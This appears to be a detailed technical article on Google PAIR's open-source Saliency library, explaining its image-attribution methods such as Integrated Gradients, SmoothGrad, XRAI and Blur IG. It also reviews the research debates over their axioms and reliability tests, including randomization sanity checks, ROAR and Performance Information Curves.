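# Google PAIR's Saliency Library: Its Attribution Methods, Use and Reliability

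## The library's origin in 2017 and its first methods

The Saliency library is an open-source Python package that helps people see which parts of an image drove a neural network's output. It produces saliency maps, which are images that score each pixel or region of an input picture by its influence on that output. The code calls these maps masks. Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) publishes the package on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, and users can install it with `pip install saliency`. It is not an official Google product, according to PAIR's project page, *Saliency Library*.

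Suppose a network labels a photograph "gazelle" because that class received the highest score. A developer may want to know whether the score came from the animal or from the grass around it, because a network that has learned to recognize grassland instead of gazelles will fail on a gazelle in a zoo. A saliency map for "gazelle" shows pixels that strongly influenced the score as bright and those that had little influence as dark. If the grass is bright, something may be wrong with either the network or the map, and most of the difficulty with these tools is telling which.

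Most of the library's methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast the network's output changes as each input value changes slightly. A large gradient at a pixel means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the output a lot. An attribution, by contrast, is the share of the output credited to one input feature, such as a pixel. Assigning credit requires a comparison, so many attribution methods also use a baseline, a reference input meant to carry no information. For images, the usual baseline is a black image.

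### From a paper's code to a package

The repository began as the code for the experiments in *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), a paper that described a way to reduce noise in saliency maps. Smilkov and Thorat wrote it with Been Kim, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, and all five worked at Google. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to 9 June 2017, the same month the paper came out. Piwheels' release list for *saliency* dates versions 0.0.1 and 0.0.2 of the installable package to 11 July 2017.

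The package was a 6.2-kilobyte source download for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Its description on the Python Package Index (PyPI), titled *Saliency Methods*, lists four techniques besides SmoothGrad: vanilla gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Users could apply SmoothGrad on top of any of them.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) had announced PAIR one day earlier, on 10 July, in *PAIR*, a post on Google's company blog. They described a research initiative on the "human side" of AI and divided its work by audience: the engineers who build AI systems, professionals such as doctors and farmers who might use them, and everyday users. They did not mention the saliency code, which plainly serves the engineers, but presented two data-visualization tools called Facets. The group had 12 full-time staff at its launch, according to Engadget's *Google’s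 ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017).

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg founded PAIR together. Wattenberg writes this in his Harvard biography, *Martin Wattenberg*, and Reeve calls Viégas a co-founder in a Google staff profile, *Googler Fernanda Viégas Designs Human-Centered AI for Everyone*. Sources differ on where the group sits within the company. Dixon and Terry (2023), writing as its co-leads in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, placed it in Google Research, while Wattenberg's biography places it in Google DeepMind.

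### Nine methods, three origins

The library has since grown to nine methods, three of which PAIR marks with an asterisk as its own. One of these, SmoothGrad, was published a month before Google announced PAIR, but two of the paper's authors were PAIR's founders.

| Method | Origin | In the July 2017 release | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | PAIR | Yes | Average of the maps of many noisy copies of the image |
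| XRAI | PAIR | No | Image regions, ranked by their average attribution |
| Guided IG | PAIR | No | Gradients added up along a route that adapts to the network |
| Integrated Gradients (IG) | Another Google team | Yes | Gradients added up along a straight line from the baseline |
| Blur IG | Another Google team | No | Gradients added up from a blurred image to the sharp one |
| Vanilla gradients | Outside Google | Yes | The gradient at the image itself |
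| Guided Backpropagation | Outside Google | Yes | The gradient, with negative values discarded on the way back |
| Occlusion | Outside Google | Yes | The fall in score after covering a patch |
| Grad-CAM | Outside Google | No | A coarse map from the last convolutional layer |

Vanilla gradients are the simplest of the nine methods. If $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$, the map is $M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$, with one derivative for each colour value of each pixel.

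Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The ordinary calculation already sets the gradient to zero wherever a unit's input was negative, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows with a worked example. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero, so only positive contributions reach the image.

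Occlusion does not use gradients. The user covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Bau Lab's *Salience Maps* notes that this is slower than a gradient method, because each patch needs its own run through the network, while a gradient method can cover the entire image in one backward pass.

Grad-CAM works at the network's last convolutional layer, where each unit responds to a large area of the image. It weights that layer's feature maps using gradients and adds them together, producing a blurry heatmap that highlights the relevant area.

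### Integrated Gradients

Much of the later library builds on IG. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from a defect of the plain gradient called saturation. Once a network's score for a class is near its ceiling, further evidence barely changes it, so the gradient at the complete image can be close to zero for the very pixels that raised the score.

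Their example is a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function equals 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 at the input, x = 2. It rises only between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so a method that relies on that gradient gives no credit to x, the function's only variable.

IG adds up the gradients along the entire straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

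$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For a photograph, this means fading the picture in from black, computing the gradient at each stage, averaging the gradients, and multiplying each pixel's average by the total change in its value. In the toy network, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. The input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full change in the output.

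That agreement follows from completeness, a property of IG which means that its attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Completeness implies a weaker property, sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, sensitivity requires that feature to have a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this test, as the toy network shows, and so does Guided Backpropagation.

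Sundararajan and colleagues also required implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every possible input should receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function the network computes. DeepLift and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, two rival methods of the time, lack it because they replace gradients with finite differences and pass these back layer by layer. The chain rule makes that procedure valid for gradients, but it does not hold for finite differences.

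Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms rather than tests on real pictures because they found no experiment that could separate the effects of strange data, a flawed network and a flawed attribution method. They held that axioms at least rule out artefacts of the method. One obvious test is to alter the pixels with the highest attribution and see whether the network's score drops, but it may drop because the altered picture looks like nothing in the training data. Another is to count how much attribution falls inside a human-drawn box around the object, but this penalises a map that correctly shows that the network used context, such as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly.

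That is too generous to IG, because the baseline is part of the method and can cause artefacts. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so any pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, as every black pixel does when the baseline is black. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same side effect for any map that multiplies gradients by pixel values. In their example of a black ball on a white background, the map never highlights the ball, even if the classifier is perfect.

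Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because an attacker can make a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope that brings its score for "elephant" to zero. A black image and an image of pure noise both qualify, but the researchers note that black may give cleaner-looking edges, so appearance plays a part in the choice even though the method is built on axioms.

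In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points on the line. Between 20 and 300 gradient calls usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation network in the same paper needed 100 to 1,000. Because of completeness, the user can check the result by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in output, and raise $m$ if they disagree. For the toy network, the attribution is 0.9 with 20 steps (counting the slope at the kink as zero), 0.95 with 40, and about 0.993 with 300.

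Some of the paper's applications are more persuasive than its side-by-side pictures. In a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a given target, several atoms received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bond contributed identically. The attributions had pointed to a fault that could be confirmed without them, which is rarely possible with photographs.

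### Is Integrated Gradients the only choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the axioms lead to IG alone. They started with the broader class of path methods, which add up gradients along any path from baseline to input, straight or not. A 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, from cost-sharing economics, seemed to show that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two more axioms. The first, linearity, requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. The second, often called dummy, requires zero attribution for any input on which the function does not depend.

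They then claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Two inputs are symmetric if swapping them never changes the function's output. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two such inputs equal credit whenever they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the picture.

Neither half of the argument held up as stated. Lerma and Lucas (2021) challenged the symmetry claim in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, but first showed what is right about it, using the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and paths from (0,0) to (1,1). The attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and that of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two always sum to 1, and they are equal on a straight path but not on one that bows to one side.

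But the symmetry condition applies only when two input features have the same starting value and the same final value. Otherwise, the path can curve. Lerma and Lucas constructed a curved path by adding to the straight line a term proportional to $(p_1 - p_2)^2 + (q_1 - q_2)^2$, where $p$ is the baseline and $q$ the input. This term is zero exactly when the condition applies, so the method preserves symmetry but still differs from IG. Lerma and Lucas acknowledged that the example is artificial and saw no reason to abandon straight lines. They also corrected the proof of completeness, which had assumed too little about the network's smoothness.

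PAIR later used the same freedom. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Guided Integrated Gradients* that a route gives two symmetric inputs equal attributions if it keeps their values equal at every point, whatever its shape otherwise.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gave counterexamples to the claim about path methods and traced the error to the borrowed theorem. That theorem was about costs, which normally rise with demand, whereas a network's score can fall as a pixel gets brighter. The paper added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls on any route that moves each input steadily from its baseline value to its final one. With this addition, the only methods that satisfy the axioms are averages over such routes. This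 result is weaker than the original claim, because many methods are averages of this kind.

The Shapley value, an alternative to integrated gradients (IG) from game theory, switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in output. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, called the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

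Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave a sound version of the uniqueness claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (journal version: Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They added an axiom called affine scale invariance, after finding that strengthening the symmetry axiom was not enough. Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when units change, so a temperature should receive the same attribution in Fahrenheit as in Celsius. This forces the path to have the same shape for every pair of baseline and input. Symmetry then forces that shape to be a straight line, which makes IG the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms.

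The other characterizations do not assume a path method. One specifies how a method must treat simple products. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a baseline of zero and both inputs at 2, the Shapley value splits the credit evenly, while IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, in proportion to how often each input enters the multiplication. Someone who thinks the proportional split is right has a reason to prefer IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and their theorems show that IG is unique only relative to axioms that a user may or may not want. The theorems do not help decide whether a black image is a sensible baseline for a given photograph.

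### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps also look noisy, with bright specks in places that seem random to a human eye. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the network might truly depend on these scattered pixels, but they conjectured that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes in the input, so its value at any single input means little.

To illustrate this, they gradually changed one image's pixel values by a very small amount in a random direction and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives changed a great deal along the way, even though the start and end images looked identical to a person and the network classified every image in between correctly. Networks made of ReLUs have kinks in their output, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect smooth derivatives.

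The remedy is to average over the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

$\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ stands for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The user chooses the noise level and the number of copies. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel value gave the best balance between a sharp map and a recognisable object, though the ideal level varied from picture to picture. The maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. The current library defaults to 15% noise and 25 copies, which saves time but makes the maps somewhat less smooth.

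$M_c$ can be any gradient-based map, so the first release could offer SmoothGrad as an addition to its other gradient methods. Adding SmoothGrad increases computing time. IG with 100 steps and 50 noisy copies takes 5,000 gradient calls for one picture.

Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad by eye, working mainly with Inception v3, a Google image classifier, and a random sample of 200 images. They judged its maps consistently more coherent than those of IG or the plain gradient, with highlights that stayed on the object. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on pictures with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. For pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted one class's map from the other's and judged that SmoothGrad separated the objects best.

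The SmoothGrad paper relies on visual comparison because nobody knows the correct map to score against. This is weak evidence of what the network does. A person who looks for highlights on a gazelle will prefer maps that highlight the gazelle, even if the network was using the grass. Display settings also affect how a map looks. The paper reports that a few extreme values can turn a map almost entirely black unless the user caps them, for instance at the 99th percentile. Randomization tests, which came a year later, check whether a map changes when the network's weights become random, and do not depend on the viewer's preferences in this way.

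Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) raised a more technical objection in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and Gaussian noise can push them outside that range. Zhou and colleagues ran SmoothGrad on 1,000 ImageNet images with 50 copies and 20% noise. Every image produced some values outside the valid range, and 12.62% of the individual pixel samples fell outside it. The network was not trained on such values, and they argue that its gradients there are meaningless and leave noise in the map that extra copies cannot remove.

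AdaptGrad, an alternative to SmoothGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, small enough that the noisy value stays within the valid range at least 95% of the time. On VGG16, a standard image classifier, AdaptGrad scored 0.561 on a measure of how concentrated the map is, compared with 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. By this measure, SmoothGrad made the plain gradient's map slightly worse.

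The objection is fair, but its size is uncertain. The 12.62% is how often samples leave the range, not how much of the remaining speckle they cause, and the tests used the highest recommended noise level. Concentration is also an indirect measure, as Zhou and colleagues concede, since a map can be concentrated on the wrong pixels. AdaptGrad also smooths least in the darkest and brightest parts of a picture, because a pixel close to either limit gets almost no noise and one exactly at the limit gets none.

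## Reliability tests and region-based maps, 2017 to 2019

As of mid-2017, researchers had justified IG with axioms and SmoothGrad with side-by-side pictures. Over the next two years researchers, many of them at Google, devised reliability tests for saliency methods. Four of the five methods in the library's first release failed at least one of these tests.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input in a way that makes no difference to the network and checked whether the map changed. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network to match. It has the same weights as the first and differs only in its first-layer biases, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted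 sum. If a unit computes $w^T x + b$ and the shift is $m$, the new bias is $b - w^T m$:

$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

The shift cancels out, so both networks give the same output and gradient for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable method should then produce the same map for both, a property they called input invariance.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed the input-shift test. Gradients multiplied by the input failed because the multiplication puts the shifted pixel values into the map. IG failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a baseline set to the darkest value in the data, which shifts with the input. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps with either baseline. SmoothGrad passes or fails along with the method it averages.

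The IG failures depend on the choice of baseline. Zero means black in the original pixel values and white in the shifted ones, so the zero-baseline test compares two different baselines. IG would also pass the checkerboard test if the user added the same checkerboard to the baseline, because the whole path would then move with the input. But few users would think to do that, and a baseline picked out of habit can produce a map that reflects the preprocessing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) still list baseline sensitivity among the common failures and want every study to report its baseline.

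Deliberate attacks need much smaller changes. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs imperceptibly, which moved the highlights of gradient and IG maps to other parts of the picture without changing the predicted label.

### Randomizing the network

A map that explains a trained network should change if someone severely damages the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using PAIR's code to compute the maps. Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the SmoothGrad paper.

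The weight test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and worked down until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps in Inception v3. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact. The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If the network's maps match those of a properly trained network, the method explains nothing about how images relate to their labels.

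They ran the weight test on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, and both tests on smaller networks with MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They compared maps using Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and calculated it both with and without the signs of the values. For photographs they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and a measure based on the direction of edges. Unrelated random maps score close to zero on all these measures.

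Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Their maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomized. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same map for the trained network as for one with completely random weights.

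IG fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible in its map after several blocks of layers had become random. The correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. IG multiplies its averaged gradients by the difference between image and baseline, so the image's shape shows through even when the gradients are noise, and a viewer could easily mistake the map for an explanation.

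Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. The detector's output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. They also used a single convolutional layer, with a 3×3 filter followed by ReLUs, to show how a network can produce edges without learning anything. A pixel's gradient in this network depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs, and therefore the gradient, is the same across a flat area but changes at an edge, so the object's outline appears in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

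### What the randomization tests can settle

The dispute over IG began before the full paper came out. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), claimed that random and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar maps. In a short reply, *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of IG's inventors, attributed the similarity to how it was measured.

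Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline their attribution is zero for any network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after the output layer was randomized. Multiplying the image by two unrelated random vectors produces maps with a correlation of 0.424, so the remaining correlation came from the image itself. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero. They studied only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, and wrote that they were not claiming to show that attribution methods are trustworthy.

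The full paper reported correlations both with and without signs, and by then the two sides largely agreed that IG's values depend on the trained network but that its images can hide this. The library's `VisualizeImageDiverging` function keeps the signs. `VisualizeImageGrayscale`, which PAIR uses in its short IG example, discards them, although they are the part of an IG map that responds most clearly to randomization.

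Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the map for a random network that reacts to any shape may highlight the digit, as the map for a trained network should. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, the network had to spot digits with their lower half missing. In another, each picture paired two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and with the trained network it highlighted the espresso.

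Guided Backpropagation's maps therefore do depend on the network for some tasks. However, Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps from tasks they designed to force a difference. It offers little reassurance for ordinary photographs of one centred object, where the original finding of failure still holds.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test favors noisy maps. Two maps of pure noise have almost no structural similarity, so a method that produces random noise without using the network gets an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well. When Binder and colleagues blurred out the regions each map scored highest, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the network better than gradients or IG did.

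They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but a map should still change when every layer is random. Researchers still use the test with that caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, applies it as a complementary diagnostic and cites Binder and colleagues' objections.

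### Remove and retrain

A more direct way to check a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how much the network's performance drops. The inventors of IG had rejected this test because the altered pictures look unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by training new networks on the altered pictures. They called the method ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

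In every training and test image, the researchers replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from scratch five times on each altered dataset. If a map ranks the most important pixels highest, accuracy should drop steeply. They tested 18 variants of gradient-based methods on three datasets, along with two controls that ignore the network: a random ranking and an edge filter.

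When 90% of ImageNet pixels were deleted at random, the accuracy of an existing network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining occurred because the pictures were unlike those the network had been trained on.

| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Food-101 accuracy (%) | Birdsnap accuracy (%) |
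|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| IG | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 69.77 | 82.90 | 64.54 |
| IG with squared SmoothGrad | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |
| Gradient with squared SmoothGrad | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |

Lower numbers are better. Removing the pixels that IG ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random, and SmoothGrad made IG worse. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares each noisy map before averaging, did far better than anything else in the table.

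The treatment of signs is probably part of the explanation. Removing the top 90% of pixels by signed value leaves those with the most negative values, which may also strongly affect the network's output. Squaring the values ranks pixels by magnitude, regardless of sign. But squaring a single map made the basic methods only slightly better than the random ranking, so most of the gain came from averaging the squares. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for this to future work.

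This result matters more to users of the library than ordinary SmoothGrad's poor score. Hooker and colleagues identified the squared version as the default in the open-source code, and PAIR's `GetSmoothedMask` function still defaults to `magnitude=True`. Users who keep the default setting get the variant that did well in ROAR instead of the average described in the 2017 paper.

ROAR has its own weaknesses. It scores maps of one network by the performance of another, which may learn to use pixels that the first ignored. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a more serious fault. The shape of the deleted area leaks information. A hole in the outline of a bird still suggests a bird, so a map that traces the object exactly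 can get a bad score. Their alternative, ROAD, reduces the leak and needs no retraining. Experiments in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) suggest that post-processing the maps can still change ROAD scores, even when it uses no information about the network. ROAR's gap between squared and ordinary SmoothGrad is too large to ignore, but the differences among the basic methods are too small to support a ranking.

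### From pixels to regions

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) kept IG but stopped relying on individual pixels. The paper explains why with invented functions of two pixels that peak when both are mid-grey, so that changing either one sharply lowers the score. The pixels matter equally at the peak, but IG sometimes gave one of them zero attribution, because its path from the baseline crosses areas where the function behaves arbitrarily. The sum of the two attributions was still reliable because completeness fixes it, so XRAI scores regions instead.

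XRAI also changes the baseline. With a black baseline, IG gives black pixels zero attribution, however much the network relies on them. In the XRAI paper's example, the centre of a black beetle gets no attribution while the bright background gets plenty. XRAI runs IG from both a black and a white baseline and combines the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel with value $x$ is $x$ away from black and $1 - x$ away from white. IG uses these distances as weights, and they always add up to 1. A black pixel gets its full weight from the white baseline. This evens out the weights but not necessarily the attributions, because the gradients along the two paths differ.

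The algorithm has three steps:

1. It divides the image into segments six times, at scales from fine to coarse. It drops segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels so that they include their own edges. Segments from different scales overlap.
2. It computes the IG attributions from the black and white baselines.
3. It starts with an empty mask and repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per new pixel, until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

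Segments rank in the order they enter the mask. Suppose segment A has 100 pixels with attributions that sum to 0.5. Segment B contains all of A plus 300 other pixels that sum to 0.3. Segment C lies elsewhere and has 200 pixels that sum to 0.3. At the start, A scores 0.5/100 = 0.005 per pixel, B scores 0.8/400 = 0.002 and C scores 0.3/200 = 0.0015, so A enters first. Only B's other 300 pixels are now outside the mask, so its score drops to 0.3/300 = 0.001. This is lower than C's score, so the final order is A, C, B.

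According to a footnote, the paper's results come from a slightly different rule, which scores each segment by the average attribution of the whole mask after adding it, although counting only the new pixels can work better. The order in this example would be the same, but the reported rule favours small segments. A fourth segment with 50 pixels summing to 0.025 would have a third of C's attribution per pixel, but it would still be added before C because it would leave the mask with a higher average (0.525/150 = 0.0035, against 0.8/300 = 0.0027).

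Kapishnikov and colleagues justify summing attributions within a region by completeness, but completeness fixes only the total for the entire image. They reason that if adding a dog to a picture of a cat lowers the score for "cat" from 1.0 to 0.6, the dog's attributions must sum to −0.4. However, the sum over one part of an image need not match the effect of adding that part. Attributions summed over regions may well be steadier than those of single pixels, but that has to be tested.

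### Performance Information Curves

To compare methods, Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced the Performance Information Curve (PIC), which the library now includes. The test takes a blurred image and sharpens its pixels in stages, starting with those that a map ranks highest. At each stage the network classifies the partly sharpened image. The curve's horizontal axis shows how much information the image contains, estimated by dividing its compressed file size by that of the original.

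One variant, the Accuracy Information Curve (AIC), plots the share of images that the network classifies correctly. The other, the Softmax Information Curve (SIC), plots the probability the network gives to the original label, as a proportion of the probability it gave that label for the sharp image. A larger area under either curve is better.

| Method | ResNet50 SIC | ResNet50 AIC | Inception SIC | Inception AIC |
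|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random ranking | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

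Kapishnikov and colleagues wrote that XRAI outperforms all other methods. XRAI leads on Inception, but on ResNet50 Grad-CAM has the higher SIC and trails by only 0.001 on AIC. The table has no error margins, so differences this small mean little. XRAI's lead over every form of IG is much larger.

The edge detector does not use the network at all, yet on ResNet50 it has a higher AIC score than black-baseline IG, 0.552 to 0.527. It loses the other three comparisons with black-baseline IG, but the ResNet50 result shows that a good AIC score does not prove that a map reflects the model.

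The measure also helps methods that produce connected regions, as XRAI does. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose compressed size over area because area would penalise such methods. Their reason was sensible, since a few pixels of outline can reveal more than a large patch of fur. But they did not apply XRAI's region step to a random map or an edge map, so the table does not show how much of XRAI's result comes from IG and how much from the segmentation. Segmentation may also explain part of XRAI's clear win at locating objects in ImageNet pictures (an area under the curve of 0.836, against 0.742 for Grad-CAM), because segments tend to follow the borders of objects regardless of the attribution.

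The paper's claim about the randomization test is even weaker. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that XRAI depends on the model because it is built on IG, and they cite Sundararajan and Taly to show that IG does. For their own evidence, they visually compare IG maps with black and white baselines for digit networks trained on correct and on random labels. The maps do look different, but they are not XRAI maps. XRAI adds segments that depend only on the image, so its maps could stay similar even when the attributions change. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports that XRAI's maps did not degrade significantly when the weights or labels were random.

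## New integration paths and a version for any framework, 2020 to 2022

XRAI groups IG's attributions into regions but still computes them along a straight line from baseline to image. Google researchers then developed two methods that change this path, Blur IG and Guided IG, and both are in the library.

Completeness cannot tell anyone which route to take, because every path method satisfies it. Take the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,1). The output rises from 0 to 2, so every route hands out 2 units of credit, but different routes divide them differently:

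| Route from (0,0) to (1,1) | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| $x_1$ moves first, then $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Both move together in a straight line (IG) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ moves first, then $x_1$ | 2 | 0 |

The product $x_1x_2$ depends on both inputs, but whichever input changes last receives all the attribution. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, and an image network combines them in far more complicated ways than a simple product.

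### Blur IG

With a black baseline, IG starts from a black image and gradually brightens it into the original photograph. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) introduced a path that starts instead from an image so blurred that it carries no information and gradually sharpens it into the original. Sundararajan was also one of IG's inventors.

Let $L(\alpha)$ be the image after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and let $L_i(\alpha)$ be the value of pixel $i$ in that image. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how wide the blur is. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

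$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F}{\partial L_i}\big(L(\alpha)\big)\; L_i'(\alpha)\; d\alpha$$

The first factor is the network's gradient at that pixel of the blurred picture, and the second is how fast the pixel's value changes as the blur changes. As with IG, the code replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps.

Gaussian blur follows the heat equation, $\partial L/\partial\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}\nabla^2 L$, where the Laplacian $\nabla^2 L$ compares a pixel's brightness with that of its surroundings. The Laplacian is negative at a rounded bright peak and positive at the bottom of a dark pit, so more blur lowers the peak and fills the pit. In scale-space theory, which studies images at successive levels of blur, this property is called causality. To justify Gaussian blur, Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that only the Gaussian filter combines causality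 with symmetry, continuity and equal treatment of all scales.

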